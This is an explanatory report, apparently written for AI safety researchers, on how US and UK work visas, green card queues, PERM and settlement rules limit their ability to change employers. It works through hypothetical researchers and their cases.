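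Changing jobs within a company can also require a filing. According to Duke University's *Required Activities For Maintaining Status*, an O-1 worker's permission ends when her title, hours or duties change substantively, and the regulation requires an amended petition for any material change. Lena could probably join another technical safety team without trouble if her duties stayed similar. Switching from research to policy might require an amendment, and USCIS might doubt that policy work is in the field where she proved her ability.

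### Moving to a nonprofit, or from a university

A safety nonprofit that wants to hire Lena would pay more to prepare an O-1A petition than an H-1B transfer, but it wouldn't have to match the going wage, because the O-1A requires no labor condition application. The regulation also accepts evidence of a high salary she has already earned, so a pay cut wouldn't necessarily ruin her case.

Nonprofits may also ask USCIS to expedite a petition at no charge if the person's work furthers the cultural or social interests of the United States. A safety group could plausibly argue that its researcher's work does. If USCIS refuses, the group can still pay for premium processing.

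Tomás has the most to gain from an O-1. On the H-1B he couldn't start at a company before October 2028. If the company that offers him a job in May 2027 files an O-1A petition in July with premium processing and USCIS approves it promptly, he could start in August 2027, 14 months earlier. The company would also avoid the proposed $103,265 H-1B charge.

There is little evidence on how often O-1 holders change employers. The Department of Homeland Security counted 328,758 workers who lost a job or changed employers in fiscal 2021 to 2025, among all groups with a grace period. H-1B workers made up 99 percent of them, according to IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). That leaves about 3,300 people across the O-1 and every other group. But H-1B workers are far more numerous, and nobody can turn the figure into a rate without a count of O-1 holders.

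### Agents and grant-funded work

The regulation lets a US agent file an O-1 petition in place of an employer for workers who are traditionally self-employed, or who use agents to arrange short-term jobs with numerous employers. A touring musician easily fits this description, but a scientist who has always held salaried posts may not.

Some lawyers interpret the agent rule generously. According to Legal Services Incorporated's *I am an individual with extraordinary ability in the sciences or business* (2023), the agent can be a professor or even a friend, as long as that person is a "U.S. person" and signs an agent agreement. The regulation allows many kinds of agent but is stricter about the kind of work. A researcher who used a friend as her agent would still have to show that her working life resembles self-employment.

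One agent's petition can cover several employers. Lena might test models for a nonprofit half the week and do contract research for a company the other half. The agent would have to submit her contracts with both and an itinerary listing the dates of work and the names and addresses of the employers and workplaces. If a university later wanted some of her time, the agent would need to file an amended petition. An artist's agent can add performances without filing one, but the regulation has no similar exception for scientists.

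A grant doesn't fit this system well because it gives Lena no employment contract to submit. The agent could become her employer, receive the grant and pay her under a contract that sets out her wage and terms. Or the foundation could commission specific research instead of making an open-ended grant. Either arrangement gives her more options than the H-1B, but she would have to plan her research in enough detail to describe it in the petition.

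The problem is familiar to independent safety researchers. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Canadian alignment researcher wondered whether a university would support a visa for as long as outside funding lasted. It is hard to find a university that will take on the paperwork and legal responsibility for someone whose work it doesn't direct.

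### A company of her own

The January 2025 guidance also helps founders. A corporation or limited liability company that a researcher owns may petition for her, according to *Updated Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*. She still can't file in her own name.

*Best Visa Options AI Startup Founders*, published by Alma, a company that sells visa services, advises founders to document that someone has real authority to supervise them, set their pay and dismiss them. That could be a board of directors or investors with governance rights. The founder then depends on the board for her status, even if she owns most of the company.

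The O-1A is still easier for a founder than the H-1B. The first approval can last three years, compared with 18 months for a majority owner on an H-1B, and the organization doesn't have to pay the going wage from its first day. A new safety nonprofit with a board and a modest grant might be able to sponsor one. Lena could also stay at her old company while the nonprofit petitions to employ her part-time, but she couldn't start the part-time work until USCIS approved the petition.

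### Confidential work

A researcher at a secretive AI company may have an excellent internal record and almost no public one. She can still assemble evidence of high pay, a critical role and an original contribution. According to the National Law Review, internal tools that several teams have adopted count as original contributions if she can document that others rely on them.

Those documents can be hard to obtain because the regulation requires evidence of an achievement to come from an officer or another responsible person at the organization where the researcher did the work. Recognized experts elsewhere may also write in support. A professor with widely cited papers can ask experts anywhere, but outside experts can't say much about research they have never seen. Lena might therefore have to ask her current managers to describe confidential work in a letter that a competitor will use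 to hire her.

To hire Asha on her H-1B, a new employer has to prove that she has the right degree and valid status and that the job is specialized. It doesn't need her old managers' opinion of her research. But if Lena, who has an O-1, leaves because she thinks the company is reckless, her old managers may be slow to write letters for her new petition or may cite confidentiality. Former colleagues could write instead, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. She would be wise to publish something, review for conferences and collect letters well before she needs them.

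### The proposal to stop deferring to earlier approvals

USCIS officers generally have to defer to an earlier approval when the same employer asks to extend the same worker's stay on the same facts, unless they find a material error, a material change in circumstances or new adverse information. On October 14, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed to remove this rule. Comments closed on November 13, according to NoticeWatch's *Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility* (2026). The change is still a proposal, so the deference rule remains in force. INDIA New England News' *Proposed US Immigration Rule Could Disproportionately Affect Indian H-1B Workers* (2026) lists the O-1 among the statuses the proposal would affect.

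The department argues that applicants must by law prove their eligibility and that deference in practice shifts this burden to the government. In *Comment on NPRM Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility*, Shen (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that employers have always had to prove their case. Deference began with a memo in 2004, and the department found deference consistent with the law when it wrote the policy into regulation in 2024.

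USCIS has dropped deference once before, from October 2017 to 2021. According to agency figures cited by Shen, the refusal rate for H-1B extensions rose from 5 percent in fiscal 2017 to 12 percent in each of the next two years, then fell to 2 percent in fiscal 2021. The share of all H-1B decisions involving a request for evidence rose from 21.4 percent in fiscal 2017 to 40.2 percent in fiscal 2019. The department's analysis compared the affected petitions with another group and found no significant difference in refusals and an increase of only 2.9 percentage points in requests for evidence.

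In February 2018 USCIS also began to demand more evidence for H-1B workers placed at clients' offices, so Shen's claim that no other policy changed in those years is overstated. A well-chosen comparison group is a better way to separate the effects of such changes from the effect of deference. The most likely result of abolishing deference is more requests for evidence, while a rise in refusals is less certain. Both sets of figures may be a poor guide to the O-1A, where officers have to judge how distinguished a person is and so have more room to disagree.

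The change would affect Lena more often than Asha. If Lena stays on the same project for six years, she needs an extension after the third, fourth and fifth years, while an H-1B worker typically needs only one. Each time, a new officer could decide that she was never extraordinary enough, and she can't appeal a refusal to extend her stay. She would also need her employer to make a convincing case for each extension, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms with it.

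The proposal would not make it harder for a researcher to leave her employer. A new employer's petition already gets no deference, because the employer and usually the work are different. Staying is therefore safer than moving today, but without deference, a researcher who stayed would face the same fresh scrutiny as one who left.

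## Why does waiting for a green card hold researchers in place?

A researcher who leaves her employer early in a green card application usually has to start again with her next employer. Once USCIS has approved the employer's petition for her, she keeps her place in the queue even if she changes employers. At the final stage, she can move to a similar job without restarting the application. A researcher born in Germany can reach that stage in two or three years, but one born in India may wait decades.

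### The route through an employer

Most employer-sponsored green cards take four steps.

1. **PERM.** The employer asks the Labor Department what the job normally pays, advertises it, and applies for a certificate that no qualified American worker is available. The day it files the application becomes the researcher's priority date.
2. **The immigrant petition.** Within 180 days of getting the certificate, the employer petitions USCIS to accept the researcher as a permanent worker. This petition is separate from the one for her H-1B or O-1.
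3. **The wait for a visa number.** The government issues a limited number of green cards each year, in order of priority date, with separate queues by category and country of birth.
4. **The final application.** When her date comes up, the researcher applies for permanent residence, either to USCIS from inside the country or at a consulate abroad.

PERM is the worst stage to leave an employer. The certificate covers one employer, one job and one area. In 2025 the Labor Department took about 16 months on average to decide an application, after several months of preparation. Even a move within the company can require a new PERM application if the duties change substantially, so an engineer with a pending application might hesitate to join her company's policy team.

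| When the researcher leaves | What she can lose | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Before USCIS approves the immigrant petition | The PERM, the petition and the priority date | Nothing |
| Less than 180 days after approval | The petition, if the employer withdraws it | The priority date |
| 180 days or more after approval, with no final application | The job offer behind the petition | The priority date and the right to H-1B extensions |
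| With a final application pending for less than 180 days | The application, if the employer withdraws its support | The priority date, if USCIS has approved the petition |
| With a final application pending for 180 days or more | Nothing, if the new job is the same or similar | The petition, the application and the priority date |

The 2016 Homeland Security rule that created the grace period also protects workers after their petitions are approved. If an employer withdraws the petition within 180 days of approval, the petition is canceled, but the worker keeps her priority date. After 180 days, the employer's withdrawing the petition or going out of business no longer cancels it. USCIS can still take the priority date away if it finds fraud or a material error, or if the government invalidates the PERM certificate.

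Even if a researcher keeps her priority date, her next employer has to complete a new PERM and file a new immigrant petition before she can rejoin the queue at her old place. The date also carries over between the three main employment categories. EB-1 covers the most distinguished researchers, EB-2 covers jobs that need an advanced degree, and EB-3 covers other professional and skilled jobs. Lerner (2026), in *EB-2 vs. EB-3*, explains that the certified PERM determines whether a worker can switch between the last two.

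An approved petition also lets a researcher stay past the H-1B's six-year limit. While she waits for a visa number, any employer can extend her H-1B by up to three years at a time. If USCIS hasn't approved a petition yet, she can get one-year extensions if at least 365 days have passed since an employer filed her PERM application or immigrant petition.

### The same or similar job

Congress created the right to transfer a final green card application to a new job in 2000, in the same law as H-1B portability. The application must have been pending for at least 180 days, and the new job must be in the "same or a similar" occupation. Under USCIS regulations, two occupations are similar if they share essential qualities or closely resemble each other. Officers compare the jobs' duties, skills, education, pay and Labor Department occupational codes.

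A researcher who tests language models at one company could easily transfer her green card application to a job testing them at another. She should also be able to move to a safety nonprofit, since lower pay matters little if the duties match. Moving from research to lobbying would be much riskier.

While the final green card application is pending, a researcher can get a work permit that doesn't name an employer, which she could use to take a grant for a year of independent research. But the green card requires a lasting job in a similar occupation, and a one-year grant may not count as one. A job at an organization she founds can qualify if the organization is a real business or nonprofit and the work resembles her old job. By contrast, a founder who tries to start the process by seeking PERM labor certification for her own job has to convince the Labor Department that the job is genuinely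 open to other candidates.

### Waiting times by country of birth

The law limits each country to 7 percent of the green cards available each year in the family and employment categories. The September 2026 *Visa Bulletin* (U.S. Department of State, 2026) lists a worldwide employment total of 186,317 for fiscal 2026. EB-2 gets 28.6 percent of that total, or about 53,300, and 7 percent of the EB-2 share is about 3,700. India and Germany start with the same allowance, although far more Indians apply. Spouses and children also count toward the allowance, so the number of Indian workers who get an EB-2 green card can be well below 3,700, unless people from other countries leave some unused.

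Each month the State Department publishes cutoff dates, and only people whose priority date is earlier than the cutoff can get a green card. The table gives the November 2026 cutoffs from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) and the time from each cutoff to December 1.

| Category | Born in India | Born in mainland China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | February 1, 2023 (3 years 10 months) | August 1, 2023 (3 years 4 months) | No wait |
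| EB-2 | November 1, 2013 (13 years 1 month) | October 1, 2021 (5 years 2 months) | April 1, 2025 (1 year 8 months) |
| EB-3 | January 22, 2014 (12 years 10 months) | January 22, 2022 (4 years 10 months) | June 15, 2024 (2 years 5 months) |

The December bulletin left the Indian dates unchanged, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). Garcia's *Visa Bulletin for December* (2026) reported no change for most other countries either.

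These times show how long the people now at the front of each queue have waited. A newcomer's wait depends on how fast the cutoff moves. UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025) gives the cutoffs from a year earlier. Over the following 12 months, the EB-2 cutoff advanced by 14 months for most countries, but by five and a half months for India and four for China. At that pace, someone born in India with a priority date of July 2025 would wait about 25 more years, and someone born in China with the same date would wait about 11. This projection is crude because the pace changes and some people leave the queue, but it shows why many Indian researchers don't expect an EB-2 green card during most of their careers.

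Cutoffs can also move backwards. India's EB-2 cutoff was July 15, 2014 in May 2026 and moved back ten months in June. In July the category became unavailable to Indians, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026), and it was still unavailable in September. People from most other countries faced no EB-2 wait in September, but in October, when the new fiscal year began, they faced a cutoff of January 1, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *India's EB-2 Cutoff Holds as November Visa Bulletin Advances Other Dates* (2026).

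Part of this instability comes from the government's restrictions on other immigrants. The State Department issued fewer immigrant visas in fiscal 2026, partly because of President Trump's policies, and moved many cutoff dates forward so that the available places would be used. Garcia reports that the department warned in December that it might have to move dates back in the coming months. A researcher who is waiting for her date to come up before she resigns therefore can't be sure when that will be, even if she is near the front of the line.

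In some months, USCIS uses a second set of cutoff dates that lets people submit the final application earlier. It did so from October to December 2026. In November, the EB-2 filing cutoff was March 15, 2026 for most countries, January 1, 2023 for China and January 15, 2015 for India. Filing early doesn't bring the green card any sooner, but it starts the 180-day clock and lets the applicant request a work permit.

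The law normally assigns applicants to a queue by place of birth, regardless of later changes in citizenship, so an Indian-born researcher who has become Canadian still waits in the Indian queue. If her husband was born in Germany, she can use his country of birth instead.

### Two researchers who leave after 18 months

Suppose Asha, the H-1B researcher who wants to leave her company in January 2027, was born in India. Her coworker Jonas, who does the same job and also has an H-1B, was born in Germany.

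On July 15, 2025, their company files a PERM application for each of them. The Labor Department certifies both 16 months later. On November 16, 2026, the company files EB-2 petitions for both and pays for fast processing, and USCIS approves them on December 1. Jonas also submits his final application on November 16, because his priority date is earlier than the filing cutoff for Germany. Asha can't submit hers yet, because her priority date is ten and a half years too late for the Indian cutoff.

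Both leave for another AI company on January 15, 2027, 18 months after the PERM filing. They keep their priority date of July 15, 2025, but their old company can still withdraw both petitions.

Jonas has more to lose in the short run. His final application has been pending for only 60 days. If the old company withdraws its petition, he has to wait while the new company repeats the whole process. If the new company files its PERM in July 2027 and certification again takes 16 months, he can submit another final application in November 2028, two years after the first. If the old company does nothing and his application is still pending on May 15, 2027, he can transfer it to the new job. He therefore has good reason to stay four more months, or at least to leave on friendly terms.

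Asha has no final application to lose. The new company has to repeat PERM for her too, but it can finish long before her date comes up, so the move may not delay her green card at all. The six-year limit on her H-1B, which falls on September 30, 2030, is a greater concern. If the old company leaves its petition in place until May 30, 2027, she can use it for H-1B extensions at any employer. If it withdraws the petition sooner, the new company should file its own PERM by September 2029 so that the required 365 days pass in time.

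After about two years with the same company, Asha can change companies without losing her place in the green card line, so the common description of Indian workers as tied to one employer for decades isn't quite right. But she will need some employer to sponsor her for perhaps 25 years, and the one she ends up with must be willing to go through PERM. Jonas will be free much sooner than Asha to spend a year on independent research or join a nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone.

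Leaving six months earlier would have been worse for both, because USCIS would not yet have approved their petitions and they would have lost their July 2025 priority date. If the queue keeps moving at the past year's pace, a priority date one year later could add more than two years to Asha's wait.

### Petitions without an employer

Researchers can avoid PERM by petitioning for themselves. There are two ways to do so.

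An EB-1A petition is for people of extraordinary ability. Its test closely resembles the O-1A test but lists ten kinds of evidence instead of eight. Lena, the researcher on an O-1A, could reuse much of her earlier evidence, although USCIS would not have to reach the same conclusion.

The other is a national interest waiver, a form of EB-2 petition. USCIS has used the same three-part test for these waivers since 2016. The researcher's proposed work must have substantial merit and national importance, she must be well placed to advance it, and waiving the job offer and PERM requirements must, on balance, benefit the country. A safety researcher could propose her own research agenda, even one her employer has rejected.

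No employer can withdraw a self-petition, and the researcher can change jobs while it is pending as long as she still intends to do the work it describes. She also saves the time PERM takes, because her priority date is the day she files. An approved self-petition supports H-1B extensions beyond six years, just as an employer's petition does.

But a self-petition doesn't let anyone skip the queue, and approval alone doesn't permit anyone to work. If Asha files a national interest waiver petition, she joins the same Indian EB-2 queue as before and still needs an H-1B employer while she waits. Jonas would currently have no wait in EB-1, so he could file an EB-1A petition and his final application on the same day.

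The choice between the two self-petitions could change Asha's wait by decades. If USCIS approves an EB-1A petition for her, she can carry her July 2025 date into the EB-1 queue. India's EB-1 cutoff advanced ten and a half months over the past year, and at that pace it would reach her date in under three years. She might be able to submit her final application, and so get her own work permit, even sooner, because the filing cutoff is already July 1, 2024. This route out of the Indian backlog is open to researchers with the most prominent public records, but usually not to capable colleagues who publish little.

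Employers can also avoid PERM by filing an EB-1 petition for an outstanding researcher. The researcher needs international recognition and three years of experience, and a private employer must have a record of research achievements and at least three full-time researchers. A large AI company easily meets the employer requirements, but a new nonprofit may not. The petition still belongs to the employer, so the researcher faces the same rules on leaving as after PERM.

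AI companies publish little about which of these routes they support. In its 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic promised to make reasonable efforts to get a visa for anyone it hired and mentioned an immigration lawyer, but it did not specify a green card route. Ellis' tabulations show no PERM filings by the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, though both may have helped staff in other ways. A researcher who can't qualify without PERM, and who joins an organization that doesn't file for it, uses up her six years on the H-1B without making progress toward a green card.

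### Applying from inside the country

Only people who apply from inside the United States have the right to transfer a final application. Samson (2026) reported in *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* that USCIS issued a memo on May 21, 2026, ordering officers to treat approval of applications made inside the country as "extraordinary discretionary relief". An agency spokesman said that people in the country temporarily would have to go home to apply, except in extraordinary circumstances. In fiscal 2023, just over half of new permanent residents, about 608,000 people, had applied from inside the country.

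Within two weeks the Department of Homeland Security softened its position, saying the policy would have "no noticeable impact on highly qualified applicants and skilled professionals" who had followed the law. Most AI researchers would fit that description. But the statement did not change the instructions to officers, who were already asking people with pending applications to demonstrate extraordinary circumstances. Samson (2026), in *Business lobbying, court ruling rattle Trump’s green card crackdown*, adds that USCIS officials had reportedly assured business leaders that most work visas would be unaffected, but as of June 10 the agency had put no such assurance in writing.

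In August USCIS adopted a second policy, which lets officers refuse an application without first asking for more evidence. Immigrant families, workers, unions and other groups sued in Boston on October 5 to challenge both policies. AILA, the immigration lawyers' association that helped bring the case, says in its press release *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation* that officers must count an applicant's decision to apply from inside the country against her. She then has to show "unusual or even outstanding" considerations in her favor. The plaintiffs asked a federal judge to block the policies, according to Law360's *Trump's Green Card Policy Shift Must Be Blocked, Groups Say*. The judge does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December, and both policies remain in force.

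The memo could keep researchers with one employer for longer, even if they all eventually get green cards. Someone who applies at a consulate gets no interim work permit and no right to switch to a similar job after 180 days. The sponsoring employer must still want to hire her when the consulate decides. If Jonas had to apply in Germany, he would need the company's support until he got his immigrant visa, instead of only until May 15, 2027.

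Even people who apply from inside the country now have more reason to keep a sponsored job. Many applicants used to let their temporary status lapse and rely on the work permit that came with the final application. Lawyers cited by Samson warn that a refusal could now lead immediately to deportation proceedings, and that people who have to leave could be barred from returning for three to ten years. A researcher who keeps her H-1B can stay in her job if USCIS refuses her application, but she loses that protection if she uses the work permit to work independently.

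### When the government suspends an employer

A researcher can also lose her place in line because of accusations against her employer. On October 8, 2026, the US government suspended Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini from the PERM green card program, citing alleged fraud and saying it wanted companies to hire more Americans (The Korea Times, *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program*, 2026).

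Reports differ on what happened to applications already in progress. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the government would reject new and pending applications, according to The Korea Times. Sellers (2026), in *U.S. freezes green card applications at Microsoft, Adobe and more*, describes a pause that left sponsored workers facing uncertainty. A researcher could keep her filing date through a pause, but she would lose her place in line if the government rejected her application. If she is near the end of her six years on an H-1B, she might also lose her extension.

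Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the accusations "completely off base", according to *Trump’s H-1B, Green Card Crackdown Could Push AI Talent Out Of US* (Pandey, 2026). He said most of the company's green card applications were for people who had worked there for years, and blamed the backlog. The backlog only partly explains this, since PERM comes before the wait for a visa number. But some long-serving staff do need a second PERM because their jobs changed while they were waiting.

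The suspension should not directly affect staff who already have an approved immigrant petition. They keep their priority date unless the government also invalidates old PERM certificates, which would put the date at risk even for workers who had done nothing wrong. Staff who had only a PERM application pending now have less reason to stay, because their application may be worthless and another company can start a new one. Researchers elsewhere have less reason to join Microsoft, because it can't start a PERM for them now. It can still use the EB-1 route for the most accomplished.

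## How much freedom does the UK Global Talent visa give?

A researcher on a Global Talent visa can leave her job, join another employer, work for herself or start an organization without a new application. Her permission to stay in the UK doesn't depend on having a job. The visa is hard to get, because she must show that she is a leader or potential leader in her field. Researchers who can't do that usually need a Skilled Worker visa, which depends on a sponsor.

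### Getting an endorsement

Most people apply in two stages. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, first sends the application to an expert body for endorsement. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Talent visa*, researchers' applications go to the academy, the British Academy, the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder. Applications from people in digital technology go to Tech Nation, which supports startups. An endorsed researcher then has three months to apply for the visa, and the Home Office makes the final decision.

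The official rules, *Immigration Rules Appendix Global Talent*, offer an AI researcher six ways to qualify. The table follows the version of March 2026.

| Route | What she must show | Does she need a job offer or host? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A post leading or directing research or innovation at an approved university or institute | Yes |
| Fellowship | A listed fellowship or award, held now or in the past five years | No |
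| Research grant | An essential role on a grant worth at least £30,000 over at least two years | Yes, with at least a year left to run |
| Peer review | A doctorate or equivalent research experience, and recommendations from eminent people | No |
| Digital technology | Technical or business achievements, and three recommendations | No |
| Prize | A prize on the official list, awarded to her by name | No |

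The first four routes are open only to active researchers at academic, industry or government research institutions. Someone who has only done independent safety research on grants may therefore not qualify through them, even though the visa would let her work that way once she had it. She could try the digital technology route, since the government guide *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* lists artificial intelligence among the eligible fields.

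Tech Nation asks for letters from three established experts who have known the applicant's work in detail for at least 12 months. She also needs evidence of two kinds of achievement, such as published research or a significant technical contribution to a company's product. A researcher at a secretive company can meet this test without a long list of papers, but she may need senior colleagues to vouch for her. Asking them before she falls out with the company is safer. Unlike Lena on her O-1A, she won't need new letters each time she changes jobs.

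In August 2026 the government extended the grant route to more than 100 companies. Alencar (2026), in *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*, reported that firms including AstraZeneca, GSK and the chip designer Arm could now endorse people themselves. Ingham (2026), in *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*, described the companies as hosts for researchers. Ingham's description fits the rules better, because a host confirms the researcher's job and role on the grant, while UKRI checks the grant.

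The visa suits established researchers much better than junior engineers, and policy or operations staff at a safety group will rarely qualify. The scheme is also small, with about 5,200 arrivals in 2022/23. That number is implied by an estimate from the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, that those arrivals would contribute a net £2.2 billion to public finances over their lifetimes, or about £420,000 each. The figures, from the Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*, exclude anyone who failed to get an endorsement.

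*Apply for the Global Talent visa*, another government guide, puts the fee at £766, of which £561 pays for the endorsement stage. The applicant also pays a healthcare surcharge, usually £1,035 a year. A five-year visa therefore costs £5,941, or £11,882 for a couple. The applicant owes this money, though an employer may choose to reimburse it. A small nonprofit that hires someone who already has the visa pays nothing for it.

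### Four moves, with and without a sponsor

Marta, from Brazil, and Kofi, from Ghana, test language models at the same AI company in London. Both arrived in January 2025. Marta has a Global Talent visa with an endorsement from the Royal Academy of Engineering, and Kofi has a Skilled Worker visa that the company sponsors. In January 2027 both want to leave.

Marta can start elsewhere as soon as her notice period ends, and she doesn't have to tell the Home Office. Kofi needs an employer that has a Home Office license to sponsor workers, offers him an eligible job at or above a minimum salary, and issues him a certificate of sponsorship. He must then apply for new permission and wait for approval before he starts. An application from inside the UK usually takes up to eight weeks, unless he pays for a faster decision. In this respect the Skilled Worker visa is stricter than the H-1B, which lets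 Asha start once her new employer has filed.

| Move | Marta, on Global Talent | Kofi, on Skilled Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI company | No application | A licensed sponsor and a new application |
| A safety nonprofit | No application, license or minimum salary for the visa | The same as for a company, so the nonprofit may first have to get a license |
| Independent research on a grant | Allowed as self-employment | A host must employ and sponsor him |
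| Her or his own organization | She can direct it and work for it from the first day | It must get a license and offer him a genuine job at the required salary |

Marta could even leave her job with no plans and spend six months looking for a research problem she believes in. She would need savings, because the visa bars her from most state benefits.

If the company dismisses Kofi, it has to report this to the Home Office, which normally cuts his remaining permission to 60 days. The 60 days run from the Home Office's notice, so he often gets some extra time. If he loses his job on January 15 and the notice is dated February 12, he has until April 13 to find a sponsor and apply, or leave.

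The government plans to relax this limit for the highest-skilled sponsored workers. The October 2026 budget promised to "work towards" giving them up to six months to find a new job, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. The change is not yet in force, and the budget passage doesn't define who would count as highest-skilled. From spring 2027, the government also plans to lower the minimum salaries for particular occupations from the median wage to the 25th percentile, which could help nonprofits that can't match company pay.

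Kofi's best option may be to switch to a Global Talent visa before he resigns. He can apply from inside the UK, and he doesn't need his employer's permission if he uses the peer review or digital technology route. Once he has the visa, he can make any of the four moves as freely as Marta.

### Ties that remain

An employer can influence whether a researcher gets the visa. On the appointment and grant routes, the employer's head of human resources has to confirm details of the researcher's job. For a grant, the employer must also declare that she is essential to the project and will spend at least half her time on it. These requirements apply only to endorsement. The visa itself permits almost any work except professional sport, so a researcher who gets it through a university post can later leave that post and keep the visa.

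A researcher on this visa still depends on her endorsement, because the Home Office will refuse to extend the visa if the endorsing body has withdrawn it. Her employer can't withdraw the endorsement. It could complain to the endorsing body, but a disagreement about research would be a weak reason for withdrawal compared with, for example, false statements in the original application. A researcher who never took up the job her endorsement was based on would be at greater risk than one who left after a year.

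Marta can ask for up to five years at a time and extend as often as she likes. Each time she extends, she must show that she earned money in the UK in her endorsed field during her last period of permission. The March 2026 rules set no minimum amount and don't require her to have a job when she applies. On a plain reading, she would meet this requirement after two years of paid research and three years of lobbying for AI regulation, but not after five years of unpaid research. If she lives on a foundation grant, a contract for specified research would be easier to present as earnings than an open-ended stipend.

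Researchers also can't control whether their endorsing body keeps its status, and it must still be approved by the Home Office when their extension is decided. Tech Nation, an endorsing body, announced in 2023 that it would close after losing government funding, but a new owner took it over and kept the endorsement service going.

### How long settlement takes

Settlement, also called indefinite leave to remain, is the UK's equivalent of a green card. Kofi needs it more than Marta because it would free him from sponsorship. Under the rules as of early December 2026, a Skilled Worker can apply after five years. Most researchers on Global Talent can apply after three, but those Tech Nation endorsed for "exceptional promise" must wait five. Time on a Skilled Worker visa counts, so if Kofi switches to Global Talent through one of the research academies in 2027, he could apply in January 2028,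 at the same time as Marta.

On November 2, 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood announced changes to these periods. Most people will wait ten years for settlement, and those who earn more will wait less (Mahmood, *Earned settlement*, 2026). In *Making sense of the government's earned settlement plans* (2026), the migrants' rights charity Right to Remain expected the government to publish the first rules in December and bring them into force in January 2027.

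| Researcher | Wait under current rules | Wait under the announced system |
|---|---|---|
| Global Talent, most endorsements and prizes | 3 years | 3 years if the visa counts as a "highest talent" route |
| Global Talent, Tech Nation "exceptional promise" | 5 years | Depends on the same definition |
| Skilled Worker earning over £125,000 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Skilled Worker earning over £50,271 | 5 years | 5 years |
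| Skilled Worker earning less, in most research jobs | 5 years | 10 years |

Marta will probably keep her three-year path, but the government hasn't guaranteed it. Salmon (2026) pointed out in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* that the consultation response left the "highest talent group" undefined until the Migration Advisory Committee reported. The committee published its *Talent routes review* (2026) on November 17 and found that Global Talent was largely meeting its objectives.

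However, the committee was concerned about low earners. It found that 8 to 21 percent of the main applicants who got visas in 2022/23 earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The range is wide because some people with no recorded earnings may have left the country or never arrived. According to 东方财富网's *高端人才交不上税？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, the committee recommended a higher income threshold at settlement and closer checks on the work people actually do.

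Even without that recommendation, the new system can delay settlement for people who do unpaid work. Right to Remain reports that most applicants will need to have earned at least £12,571 a year for at least three years. Suppose Marta spends 2027 setting up a safety nonprofit and pays herself nothing. In January 2028 she would have only two qualifying years, so she would have to wait for settlement even if her visa still allowed it after three years. She could stay in the UK and continue her work in the meantime. A grant that paid her an ordinary salary would avoid the delay.

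Kofi would have a stronger reason to stay where he is. Suppose he earns £140,000. The original proposal allowed settlement after three years of earnings above the top threshold, according to wired-gov, so he could apply in January 2028. If he leaves in January 2027 for a nonprofit that pays £70,000, he has to wait until January 2030. If the nonprofit pays £45,000, and the visa rules allow that salary for his job, he may have to wait until 2035, because the five-year path requires more than £50,271 in at least three of the previous five years and he would have only two. The economist Jonathan Portes told Parliament that the settlement plans would damage labor mobility (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes*). His argument is persuasive for a Skilled Worker who wants to move from a company to a nonprofit, because the pay cut could add years of dependence on a sponsor.

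The new conditions will apply to people already in the UK, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026). These conditions include a clean criminal record, no debt to the government and better English. The chair of Parliament's Home Affairs Committee wrote in a November letter, included in the committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), that the long wait for details had left many people unable to make major life decisions.

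The March 2026 rules require the partner of a Global Talent holder to spend five years in the UK before settling, even if the holder settles after three. Under the new system, a partner who arrives with the main applicant will be able to settle at the same time.

### Working in London

London is one of the few cities outside the United States where a safety researcher can change employers several times without moving house. Google DeepMind is headquartered there, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and several smaller safety groups also recruit there. Marta can consider any of them without asking whether they have a sponsor license, while Kofi has to ask. The smallest groups are the least likely to have one.

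Employment contracts can restrict both Marta and Kofi. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete clauses to stop some UK staff from joining a rival for up to a year after leaving. Marta could spend such a year on independent research if the clause allowed it. Kofi's 60 days would run out long before the clause expired, so he would need a sponsor that his old employer didn't consider a competitor.

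At the Institute, the barrier is nationality. Civil service jobs are generally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and to some Europeans and others with particular residence rights. Kofi meets the standard nationality rule because Ghana is in the Commonwealth. Marta doesn't, because Brazil is outside it, even though her visa lets her take almost any job in the country. The Institute can make exceptions, and in its 2025 job advertisements it encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet the rule.

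Successful candidates also need security clearance. They all go through basic checks on identity, employment history and criminal record, and the advertisements listed a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. The government normally expects three years' residence in the UK for that check and five for the next level up. In January 2027 Marta and Kofi have each been in the country for two years, so both might have to wait for some posts. A visa can't shorten this period. For a researcher who leaves a company to test its models for the government, clearance may take longer than the job search.

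### Joining a US organization

Marta's visa lets her change employers freely only within the UK. If a company in San Francisco offers her a job there, she needs an H-1B, an O-1A or some other US status. She is worse placed than Asha, who already has an H-1B. A company that sought an H-1B for Marta might also have to pay the $100,000 charge if the courts stop blocking it. Some of the evidence behind Marta's UK endorsement could support an O-1A petition, but USCIS would make its own assessment.

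A US company that has employed her in its London office for a year may also be able to transfer her to the United States on an L-1, a status for staff who move within a company. She couldn't work for a different employer on that status, so she would give up the freedom she has in London.

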